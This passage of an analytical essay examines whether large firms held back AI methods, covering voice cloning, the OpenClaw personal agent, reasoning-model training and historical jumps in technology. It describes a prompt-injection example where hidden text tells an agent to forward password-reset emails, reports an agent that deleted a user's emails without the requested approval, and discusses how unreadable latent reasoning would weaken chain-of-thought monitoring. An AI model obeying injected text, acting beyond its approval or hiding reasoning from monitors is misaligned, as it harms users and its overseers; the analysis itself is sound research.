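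Meta removed the code one day after WIRED discovered it (Constantin, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, 2026). Cooper Quintin and Rindala Alajaji of EFF called the removal a reversal and credited public pressure (*VICTORY*, 2026). But the removal doesn't commit Meta to anything, and the company could restore the code with an update. In late October, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey asked how Meta had tested the glasses for safety and human rights risks, and wanted answers before Thanksgiving (Slashdot, *Two US Senators Raise Privacy Concerns About Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'*, 2026; see also Dent, *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses*, 2026).

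### Voice cloning: Adobe's VoCo

Adobe demonstrated VoCo, a voice-editing program, in November 2016. An editor typed new words into a transcript, and the program spoke them in the recorded person's voice. It needed about 20 minutes of that person's speech. VoCo cut the recording into tiny pieces, chose ones that matched the required sounds, came from long unbroken stretches and joined smoothly, and stitched them together. Its presenter, Zeyu Jin, told fxguide's *What sorcery is this?* that it was not a neural network, though many viewers had assumed it was.

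Adobe never sold VoCo. The demonstration alarmed people who worried about fraud, but there is little evidence that this alarm kept Adobe from releasing it. Within days of the demonstration, an Adobe employee told Herman, a freelance audio editor who had asked to test VoCo, that it was a research prototype with no planned release. A spokesperson told Archer News that it "may or may not be released". Jin did discuss misuse, saying in ITBusiness.ca's *Future Adobe products could let you put words into someone’s mouth* that Adobe would have to find a way to detect the tool's use. But he also told fxguide that he expected the future of synthetic speech to lie in neural networks, which suggests that the researchers already saw VoCo's method as a dead end.

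Jin later helped Adobe ship a different system, which translates a video while keeping the speaker's voice. In Adobe Research's *The Story of Project Dub Dub Dub* (2025), he says "an impressive demo is a completely different thing" from a reliable product. His colleagues auditioned 7,000 voices to choose 480 speakers for the first training set and completely rebuilt the model between its 2023 demonstration and its release. VoCo is therefore a weak example of reluctance to ship, and the nine years between the two systems mostly reflect technical work.

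### Microsoft's VALL-E

By January 2023, a three-second sample was enough to clone a voice. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) described VALL-E, a Microsoft system that treats speech much as MusicLM treats music. An existing compressor, EnCodec, turns each second of sound into 75 frames of eight codes. One transformer takes the text and the sample and predicts the first code of every frame in order. A second network predicts the other seven codes, with one pass over the whole clip for each. Ten seconds of speech therefore takes 750 sequential predictions plus seven passes, instead of the 6,000 sequential predictions needed to generate every code in order.

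The other big change was the training data. Earlier systems learned from at most 600 hours of speech, usually clean studio recordings. Wang and colleagues used 60,000 hours from more than 7,000 speakers, transcribed by speech-recognition software that made some mistakes. On a five-point scale of similarity to the real speaker, listeners rated the clones 0.93 points higher than those of the best earlier system.

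Wang and colleagues concluded that researchers had underestimated the value of simply using more data. The recordings had been public since 2020, and their paper cites work from 2018 that had already cloned some voices from three seconds of speech. Part of the delay before 2023 therefore came from researchers not expecting the approach to work, rather than from reluctance.

Microsoft did not release its voice-cloning model, VALL-E, to the public. The company's *VALL-E Family* warns that people could use it to impersonate a speaker or fool voice-identification systems. In May 2023 a moderator told Barton (2023), who had asked in *How do we gain access to VALL-E?* which subscription to buy, that there was no public access and no waiting list. Microsoft's researchers judged the next version's speech as natural as human speech on two standard tests, but the company called it "purely a research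 project" and said it had no plans to make it a product.

### OpenAI's Voice Engine

OpenAI built its own voice cloner, Voice Engine, in late 2022. It is a diffusion model that needs only a 15-second sample of the speaker. According to *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), OpenAI first used the model for spoken conversations with ChatGPT in September 2023. In November it gave outside programmers six preset voices, all based on recordings by professional actors. Customers could not clone a voice of their choosing.

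BGR, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI had planned to widen access to its voice-cloning model by offering it to 100 developers on 7 March 2024, and had already set prices. The company postponed the launch and described the model publicly on 29 March instead. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) gives the danger of impersonation, particularly in an election year, as the reason. In it, OpenAI urged banks to stop using voices as passwords, and said any wide release should include a check that speakers had consented and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to copy.

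Fortune's (2024) report on the announcement also mentioned an investigation in New Hampshire. Shortly before the state's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters had received calls in which a fake Joe Biden urged them not to vote. The magician who made the recording told NBC he had used ElevenLabs' software. The political consultant behind the calls later received a $6 million federal fine.

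OpenAI has relaxed its limits only slightly since then. In *Updates for developers building with voice*, Salama (2025) announced broader access in December 2025, but only for "eligible customers", a restriction that still applied in autumn 2026. Customers must upload a voice sample of up to 60 seconds and a recording of the speaker reading a fixed consent sentence, and an organisation can make at most 20 voices this way. OpenAI now lets any programmer create a voice from a written description, which avoids copying a real person.

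### ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs opened its voice cloner to the public on 23 January 2023, the same month Microsoft described VALL-E. Piotr Dąbkowski, a former Google engineer, and Mati Staniszewski, who had worked at the software company Palantir, had founded ElevenLabs the year before and raised $2 million. ElevenLabs (2023) said it could clone a voice from five seconds of speech, "a feat previously unheard of", but Microsoft had just reported doing so with three seconds. *Synthetic Speech Startup ElevenLabs Raises $2M for AI Voices With Context-Relevant Emotion* (2023) reported that Staniszewski recommended a full minute of speech, and that the product had about 500 early users and another 5,000 people waiting.

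Within days, users of the web forum 4chan were posting clips of cloned celebrity voices reading racist, sexist and homophobic abuse (AFP, *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum*, 2023). In one clip, a clone of the actor Emma Watson's voice read from *Mein Kampf*. ElevenLabs considered checking every cloning request by hand, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. It decided to limit cloning to paying customers, because free anonymous accounts had made the offensive clips. It also promised a tool for checking whether a recording came from its software (PC Gamer, *AI company promises changes*).

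None of this slowed its growth. By June 2023 the company had more than a million registered users and had raised another $19 million from investors (ElevenLabs, 2023). It had 15 employees and no office, according to PrivacyTools.

Voice cloning has met the four tests for reluctance since late 2022, when OpenAI had a working system and chose not to sell it. But the public waited only two or three months for a comparable product. OpenAI's restrictions have lasted about four years, and they affect who sells cloned voices much more than whether people can get them. Other large companies are less strict. Elon Musk's xAI now lets customers clone a voice from a clip of up to two minutes.

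### Personal agents and prompt injection

A personal agent is a program that uses a language model to do tasks on its owner's computer, such as answering email, editing files or booking a table. The program gives the model a request and a list of tools. The model replies with an action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the job is finished. Hobbyists had this loop working by spring 2023 with a program called Auto-GPT, but on long tasks the models of the time strayed from the task or repeated themselves.

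Large firms worried most about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. A language model receives its owner's request and the contents of an email as one sequence of tokens, and it cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. If someone asks an agent to summarise the day's messages, one of them might contain a line in white text telling it to forward all password-reset emails to a stranger. A person would not see the line, but the model may follow it. Simon Willison, the programmer who named the attack in 2022, argues that the danger is greatest when an agent can read private data, read text from strangers and send information out, all of which a useful personal assistant needs to do.

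Anthropic measured the problem in August 2025, before letting 1,000 subscribers try an agent that worked in their web browser. The agent did what the attacker wanted in 23.6% of 123 test attacks. New defences reduced the rate to 11.2%. If each attempt independently had an 11.2% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 70% of the time. Anthropic designed the attacks to be difficult, so ordinary web pages are much safer than this implies, but few people would trust a human assistant with that record to use their bank account.

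The large firms sold agents, but with restrictions. OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, introduced in January 2025, ran on OpenAI's own computers and asked users to take over when a site required a password. Firms were mainly reluctant to combine access to a person's files, accounts and messages in one assistant that could act without asking.

### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, had no such reservations and released a free personal agent in November 2025. He built it largely by himself, using AI tools to write much of the code. He called it Clawdbot, but after Anthropic objected that the name was too close to Claude, it became Moltbot and then OpenClaw. It ran on the owner's computer, accepted instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, saved notes from one conversation to the next and checked at intervals for tasks to do. Steinberger didn't have to train a model,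 because users connected OpenClaw to one from Anthropic, OpenAI or another company. By early February 2026 it had more than 100,000 stars, a form of bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Security researchers found serious problems almost at once. In one version, clicking a malicious link could give an attacker control of the agent. Steinberger's team fixed this flaw at the end of January. The security company Koi found that 341 of the 2,857 add-ons it examined in OpenClaw's public library were malicious. Many were designed to trick users into installing software that stole passwords. Another company, Censys, counted more than 20,000 copies of the program that anyone on the internet could reach, though many required a password.

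Most of these problems were ordinary security failures rather than prompt injection. The agent could also do damage without an attacker. Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety at Meta, told her agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for approval. It lost that instruction during a long session and began deleting messages, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

Firms both restricted OpenClaw and tried to build on it. A Meta executive told staff to keep it off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Chinese authorities warned state-owned companies against installing it. OpenClaw began scanning add-ons for malicious code, and Nvidia released a version with tighter controls in March. In February, OpenAI hired Steinberger to work on personal agents and said it would support OpenClaw as an independent open-source project. OpenAI evidently thought he had shown demand for a product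 it had been approaching cautiously.

It is hard to say how long the method had been ready. The loop was public in 2023, but the models were not good enough then. By spring 2025 Anthropic was selling Claude Code, a programming agent that could run commands on a customer's computer with permission, so a capable firm could probably have built something like OpenClaw by then. That gives a holding time of roughly six to nine months, or close to zero if only the models of late 2025 were reliable enough.

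### The three cases side by side

| | Face search | Voice cloning | Personal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider had | Clearview: a few engineers, $200,000 from an early investor, scraped photographs | ElevenLabs: two founders, $2 million, its own trained model | OpenClaw: one main developer, rented models |
| Likely feasible date | 2015 | late 2022 | spring to autumn 2025 |
| Holding time | about 1 year to FindFace, 3 to 4 to Clearview | 2 to 3 months | up to 9 months |
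| Harm on record | loss of privacy for millions, wrongful arrests | fake celebrity speech, election calls, fraud | stolen passwords, deleted email |
| Large firms since then | Meta built the feature and removed it | OpenAI still restricts cloning, xAI sells it | OpenAI hired the developer |

The outsiders needed little money because others had already paid for the expensive parts. Google and Facebook had published their face-recognition research, and Steinberger's users rented models that had cost far more to train than he could have spent. ElevenLabs had to train its own model but could draw on years of public research into speech.

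Voice cloning and personal agents had shorter holding times than face search, but three hand-picked cases are far too few to establish that outsiders are moving faster. The difference may also reflect how much data each method required. Clearview had to gather billions of photographs before its product was useful, while an agent is useful as soon as its owner connects an email account.

Harm is even harder to compare, because password theft is usually discovered, but someone a stalker identified from a photograph may never learn how it happened. The large firms' fears were broadly justified in all three cases, but their caution did not prevent the harm because others released the products anyway.

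### The cases nobody records

These stories have the same selection problem as generated music. People write about a shelved method after an outsider has made it famous. If every firm holds back, no product or scandal follows, and usually nobody writes a book about the method.

Suppose large firms shelve 100 working methods, and outsiders eventually ship 20 of them. Journalists record 18 of those 20, but only 4 of the 80 that nobody shipped. A reader of the record would find that outsiders broke through in 18 of 22 cases, or 82%, when the true figure is 20%. In general, if outsiders ship a fraction q of shelved methods, and the record includes a share a of those and a share b of the rest, the apparent fraction is

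qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

Only q is useful to a forecaster estimating the chance that one of many possible actors will move, and case histories provide very little evidence about a or b.

The same problem distorts estimates of holding times. A wait can be measured only once somebody ships the product, so collections of finished cases leave out the longest waits, including technologies that have stayed unused for decades, and their average wait will be too short. Such collections may also exaggerate harm, because a tool that causes a scandal attracts more reporters than one that people use quietly.

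A better sample would start with methods that were listed before anyone knew what would happen to them. Adobe's annual conference could provide such a list, because its researchers show a set of experimental tools there each year. fxguide noted in 2016 that many earlier ones had later appeared in Adobe's products. Someone could take every tool from a few of those years, check which ones Adobe or a rival eventually shipped, and ask the researchers why work on the others stopped. The list would still leave out projects that a company abandoned before showing them publicly.

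## Experiments on how much known methods add to existing models

Experiments give a better estimate of how much ability went unused than case histories do. A case history can date a delay, but models, data and computers all improved during the delay, so it can't isolate what the technique would have added. In an experiment, a researcher tests one trained model with and without a technique and attributes the difference to the technique. Such comparisons show that techniques that need little compute often help as much as several times more training compute. They also show that a technique may do little for a model too weak to use it, which is the main reason to doubt that today's reasoning models could have arrived years earlier.

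### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain as a common unit for improvements on different tests, because ten extra points on a maths test are hard to compare with ten on a general-knowledge quiz. If a technique lets a model trained with compute C match a similar model that was trained with compute C′ and doesn't use the technique, the gain is C′ / C.

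Davidson and colleagues worked from scores in other people's papers and ran no experiments of their own. In one 2021 paper, a model wrote 100 solutions to each school maths problem, and a second model, the verifier, picked the one it rated most likely to be right. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so adding the verifier helped at least as much as a 26-fold increase in training compute.

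Often no published model matches the score so closely, and the estimate then depends on a line through a few points. For example, a later verifier added 8 points to a maths score. In the same tests, 200 times more compute had added 20 points, so Davidson and colleagues estimated that the verifier was equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8, times more compute.

They sorted the techniques into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding (programs that organise a model's work, as in agents), choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. The table gives examples of each.

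| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: Toolformer, which uses a calculator, search engine and calendar | over 20 on facts, maths and dates, none on translation | 0.1% | same |
| Prompting: asking for step-by-step reasoning | about 9 on several tests, less on others | none | up to 10 times |
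| Scaffolding: an agent that tries, tests and revises programs | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times |
| Choosing answers: a verifier with 100 candidates | over 26 on school maths | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data: fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 in general science, over 67 in hard maths | 10% | same |
| Data: InstructGPT's training on human examples and ratings | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | same |

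Most gains were above 5 and many were above 20, while the one-time training typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining. These costs exclude staff time. One verifier needed 800,000 human judgements, which would take more than a thousand hours at five seconds each.

Several errors push the estimates upwards. Researchers tend to choose tests on which their technique does well. When extra compute barely improves a score, even a small improvement from a technique seems equivalent to an enormous increase in compute, and one fitted line gave an implausible gain of 1.2 million. The step-by-step prompting figure comes from Google's PaLM models, and the largest of these was easy to beat because it was trained too little for its size. The gains were smaller when Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models.

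A gain at one scale may not hold at another either. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that saves 10% in a small training run and is four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. We also can't multiply the gains of several techniques together, because two of them may fix the same mistakes. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* tried to predict the combined effect and concluded that the data were insufficient. The typical size of these gains is more trustworthy than the figure in any single row of the table.

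### Converting a gain into years

If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, a gain of G is worth ln G / ln g years of growth. With fourfold growth, a tenfold gain is worth ln 10 / ln 4, or about 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth since 2020 at fivefold a year, which reduces the figure to 1.4 years. The 90% interval for growth is fourfold to sixfold, which gives a range of 1.3 to 1.7 years.

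But Epoch AI's trend follows the models that used the most compute, which aren't always the most capable. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cited a December statement by Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations. GPT-4 probably used about 2 × 10²⁵. If the best models' compute grew only fivefold in the three years after GPT-4's release, a tenfold gain would equal more than four years of growth. That probably understates the growth, since Anthropic's statement doesn't rule out that its strongest models used more.

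Converting a gain into years of compute growth also overstates how many years of progress it represents, because algorithms improve too. If compute grew fivefold every year and better algorithms tripled the value of each unit of compute every year, a tenfold gain would equal only about ten months of progress.

### The step-by-step prompt

Step-by-step reasoning is the best test case for whether a known method went unused, because people found it early and later built a new generation of models on it. In 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on GPT-3, noticed that the model did arithmetic better when a character explained the steps. This helps because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation and a place to store partial results.

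The idea reached a wide audience in 2022, when Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few worked solutions in the prompt for the model to imitate. The largest PaLM model's score on a set of school maths problems rose from 18% to 57%.

People disagree about whether the year and a half between the two slowed progress much. Some argue that it did, because laboratories began training models on written reasoning only after the trick became public. Others reply that researchers working on maths would have tried it anyway, and that it spread as soon as models were good enough to benefit. The experiments mostly support the second view. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" to each question. On easy arithmetic problems, this raised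 the original GPT-3's accuracy from 3% to about 20% and a later version's from 18% to 79%, so the trick would have been much less useful to a wider audience in 2020.

### How reasoning models learn

A prompt can ask for reasoning, but training can make a model better at it. OpenAI released the first models trained this way on a large scale, the o1 series, in September 2024. The usual method is reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check:

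1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, say 16, with its working.
2. A program checks each final answer and awards 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

In a common version, if attempt i earns rᵢ points, and the group has mean m and standard deviation s, the strength of the push is

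Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s.

With 4 correct attempts out of 16, each correct one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, their scores don't differ, so the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, compared with 1.6% for a model that solves it one time in a thousand. Easier problems can help a weak model get started, but most of its practice on hard ones will be wasted.

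The Chinese company DeepSeek published a reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, four months after o1. For an experimental version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on examples of reasoning. DeepSeek reported that the model's score on AIME, an American school maths contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Lambert's *Lecture 5* describes a simpler copy that followed in February, with public code, data and weights. Outsiders could evidently reproduce the basic method quickly once they knew it worked.

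Small sets of examples worked too. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,000 problems with written reasoning. If the model tried to stop early, they could add "Wait" to make it continue. The model solved 17 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, up from 8. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip per hour.

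But s1's examples came from one of Google's reasoning models. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) examined whether the source of such examples matters. Just 20 long solutions from a reasoning model greatly improved Qwen2.5-32B, but solutions from people or from ordinary models did not work as well, even after careful editing. The small-dataset recipe was cheap partly because others had already built a reasoning model that could supply the examples, so it is poor evidence that somebody could have made the first reasoning model for a few dollars in 2023.

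### Whether the ability was already there

If reinforcement learning only brings out reasoning that a pretrained model already has, the ability was already there, unused, when pretraining ended. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues for this view, claiming that "all reasoning paths are already embedded in the base model". It relies on the result, mentioned earlier, that pretrained models catch up with their reinforcement-learning-trained versions when given enough attempts.

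Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that a model with many attempts can reach the right number through bad reasoning. When they count an attempt only if both the working and the answer are correct, the trained models do better than the base models. The objection is fair for maths contests whose answers are short whole numbers, but this way of scoring requires a person or another model to judge the working reliably.

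*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao, Li and colleagues, found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on a maths test by 21 points, compared with 29 points for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards did little for models from other families. Qwen's pretraining had evidently given it abilities that almost any further training could bring out. The result is also a reason for caution about the field's evidence in general, since so many of these experiments use Qwen models.

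### Could reasoning models have come sooner?

The most direct test is to apply a 2025 recipe to an older model. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two Alibaba models of the same size on about 800 worked examples. Qwen1.5-32B, from spring 2024, then scored about 10% on the 2024 AIME, while Qwen2.5-32B, from that September, scored about 60%. The newer model may have seen some of the problems during pretraining, because the contest took place in early 2024, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

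Earlier attempts at the training method also had modest results. In 2022 Zelikman, Wu and colleagues described *STaR*, in which a model writes solutions and is then trained on those that reach the right answer. It raised a 6-billion-parameter model's score on school maths problems from 5.8% to only 10.7%. Some months before o1, *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tried several algorithms on Meta's Llama 2 models. The models improved, but they rarely found solutions very different from those they could already produce after ordinary fine-tuning.

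Lambert says multiple sources suggest that this kind of training became viable only with pretrained models from about 2024 onwards. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, attribute part of the wait to earlier models not benefiting much from more time to think. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) calls the choice of starting model decisive, but *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) says it is still unclear what makes a model respond well to reinforcement learning. Size is certainly not the whole answer, because the two models in *LIMO* were equally large. Pretraining on more maths and code seems to help.

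These experiments all used open models, and the leading laboratories had better ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 may have been good enough to learn to reason as early as 2022, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI has never published the weights. If it was, a determined team could perhaps have released a reasoning model in 2023, about a year before o1. If it wasn't, reasoning models were probably delayed by a few months at most.

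The delay came from neglect or weak base models much more than from reluctance. Every laboratory wanted to sell better reasoning, and it brought no new lawsuits. In May 2023, OpenAI published research on checking each step of a model's maths, which suggests it was not avoiding the method.

### The jump in 2024

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. It used a curve fitted to the scores of earlier OpenAI models to estimate the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which GPT-4o's pretraining compute would have had to increase to match o1. The gain was about ninefold on a test of advanced science questions. Across several tests and pairs of models, the central estimate was about tenfold, with a range from 1 to 100. If compute grows fivefold a year, the central estimate equals 1.4 years of growth, with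 a range from zero to almost three years.

The estimate has weaknesses. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly which model each reasoning model was built from. Reasoning models also use far more computation per answer, and in the Claude models that Epoch AI examined, roughly half of the gain came from longer thinking. About 10% of the tests showed essentially no improvement.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same event in data on AI progress over time. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, separate straight lines for ordinary and reasoning models described the data best. The reasoning line started higher (the one-off jump) and rose two to three times as fast.

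The faster rate of progress has mattered more than the jump. On Epoch AI's general index, reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. Over two years, the difference comes to 16 points, or 2.7 years of progress at the old rate. A forecaster who correctly predicted the size of the jump but assumed the old rate would continue would still have underestimated progress by that much.

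Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1's release, so the method may not explain all of it. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on maths and programming, where programs can check answers. The fourth, which gives models unusual machine-learning problems and only five attempts, showed no acceleration.

### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

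Laboratories have a clearer reason to avoid another method, in which a model reasons in internal numbers that people can't read. Normally, a model converts its hidden state, a long list of numbers, into a single token and then takes that token as input for the next step. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 16 bits, while its hidden state has 768 numbers that take up more than 12,000 bits. Much of the discarded information is probably useless for the next step, but some may be useful.

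Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, San Diego, tested a way around this in December 2024. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* describes their system, Coconut. The researchers first trained GPT-2 on written solutions, then replaced the written steps with hidden ones a few at a time. In a hidden step, the model takes its last hidden state, rather than a word, as its next input.

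| Method | School maths problems | Logic puzzles that need planning |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |

Coconut used about a third as many steps as written reasoning on both tests. Hao and colleagues found signs that a hidden state could represent several possible next moves at once, whereas a written sentence commits the model to one. That would explain the puzzle result. However, a rival method that gradually deleted the written steps and fed no hidden states back scored 98.2% on the same puzzles. Coconut also did clearly worse than written reasoning on maths, which customers care about more than puzzles.

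The safety objection is that people could no longer see what the model is doing. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) made this case in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere. A model that has to write out its working for a hard task may also write down a plan to cheat or cause harm, which a monitor can catch. They admit that the written reasoning is often incomplete, but they urge developers to measure how readable it is and to treat any loss of readability as a drawback when choosing a design or training method.

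There is little public sign that anyone switched in 2026 to models that reason mainly in hidden states. Lambert's history of open reasoning models, which runs to April of that year, includes no such model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reveal much less about how their models work, so outsiders would find it harder to spot a change there.

It is too early to say that reluctance has delayed the use of hidden reasoning. The method is known and any large laboratory could try it, but there are also practical reasons not to. Each hidden step depends on the one before, so training must work through them in order, while a model can train on all the tokens of a written solution at once. Nobody has published a compute-equivalent gain for hidden reasoning in a leading model. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and hidden reasoning might outperform written reasoning in a larger model. If it did, a laboratory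 that cared less about readability could gain an advantage that its rivals had deliberately passed up.

### Has hidden ability shrunk since GPT-4?

AI labs now spend far more on post-training than they did when GPT-4 came out, which should leave less ability undiscovered. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for using the abilities it has, at least on tasks like those it trains on. Outside testers who spent months improving scaffolding have sometimes gained less than they would have by waiting for the next model. Spending much more on each answer might still achieve some progress months earlier, but few customers would pay that much.

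Recent examples show that known methods can still improve a model a lot after its first release. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* reports that a second round of post-training raised the average score of the small open model OLMoE from 35 to 48, with most of the pretraining unchanged. Goemans and colleagues argue that simple additions help less as models improve, but that complicated systems of agents and tools can help more. Companies have also put much more effort into improving models at programming than at tasks such as running a shop or operating office software through a screen.

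Hidden ability has probably shrunk in maths and programming, where training has been heaviest. For long, untidy tasks that no program can grade, there is no good measurement of whether it has shrunk or grown. Pretraining loss, a measure of how well the raw model predicts text, doesn't settle the question either, because it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

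Tests can't set an upper limit on a model's abilities either, because a model that fails a task might succeed with a different prompt, different tools or more time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

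More attempts with the same set-up would not have fixed this. If a model fails 100 independent attempts at a task, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its success rate with that set-up is below about 3%, but this bound does not apply to a scaffold that nobody has written yet.

Goemans and colleagues call a model's absolute ceiling "an increasingly elusive target" and suggest asking instead what a person with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. A developer can test that with a fixed budget and a deadline, and some company safety policies add a margin for later improvements. The developer still has to guess how skilled and patient the person will be. The result also goes out of date when somebody publishes a better scaffold, which anyone with access to the model can copy for almost nothing.

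## What the history of other technologies shows

Experiments can measure what a technique adds to a model, but not how often an unused method leads to a sudden jump. Older technologies have much longer records than AI, and researchers have searched those records for sudden jumps, quick catch-up after a pause, and valuable inventions that people chose not to use. They found that large jumps are uncommon and that clear cases of catch-up after a pause are rarer still.

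### Jumps in 38 trends

The research group AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early it arrived. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last revised substantially in 2020, gives an example. A record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the machine is 95 years early. In symbols, if the record was rising by r units a year,

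D = (x₁ − x₀) / r − (t₁ − t₀),

where x₀ and x₁ are the old and new records, and t₀ and t₁ are their dates. For a record that grows by a steady percentage, the same formula works on the logarithms.

The researchers counted any jump of at least ten years and called it large if it reached a hundred. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to stand out. To find trends, they began with inventions that they or others suspected of causing a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and then looked for data. Because this method favors trends with jumps, their figures are a loose upper limit on how often technologies in general make jumps.

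*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends. Of these, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all of the large, robust jumps. The explanations below mostly follow that paper, and several are guesses.

| Event | Record it broke | Years early | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | tallest structure | over 1,000 | start of a burst of pyramid building |
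| Great Eastern, 1858 | largest ship | about 400 | known means on a new scale |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 | electricity replaced ships |
| Second cable, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 | a better cable, after years without enough backers |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude | 227 | known means for an unusual purpose |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed across the Atlantic | 351 | aircraft gained enough range |
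| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | longest bridge span | over 100 | new design theory and a very busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 | new physics and enormous spending |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 | rockets gained enough range |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | highest working temperature | 140 | new family of materials |

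On average, a trend had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a large, robust jump in any given year. At that rate, someone who followed 50 independent trends for ten years would have a 39% chance of seeing at least one. Such jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the data.

Grace noticed that jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Reasoning models fit the same pattern in 2024, when a one-off gain came with faster progress.

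Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, made a jump of even ten years, although the image data covered only about two years before AlexNet, the neural network that won the main contest in 2012. The ten-year minimum also limits what the study can show about AI today, because advances far smaller than that have surprised people who follow AI closely. Epoch AI's central estimate equates the gain from the first reasoning models with 1.4 years of growth in computing, and Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of its trend.

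### The Great Eastern

The Great Eastern is the best example of a jump that needed no new discovery. Iron hulls and steam engines already existed, and Isambard Kingdom Brunel used them on a much larger scale in this passenger ship. According to Grace, it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* lists it at 18,915 gross tons, compared with 3,270 for Brunel's previous ship, the Great Britain.

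No complete record of the world's largest ships exists for the period, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's biggest warships. By that comparison, the ship was about 400 years ahead of the trend. The figure can get this high when earlier growth is slow. For example, if record size grew by 0.4% a year, a ship five times as large as the record would be ln 5 / ln 1.004, or about 403 years, ahead. At 4% a year, it would be only 41 years ahead.

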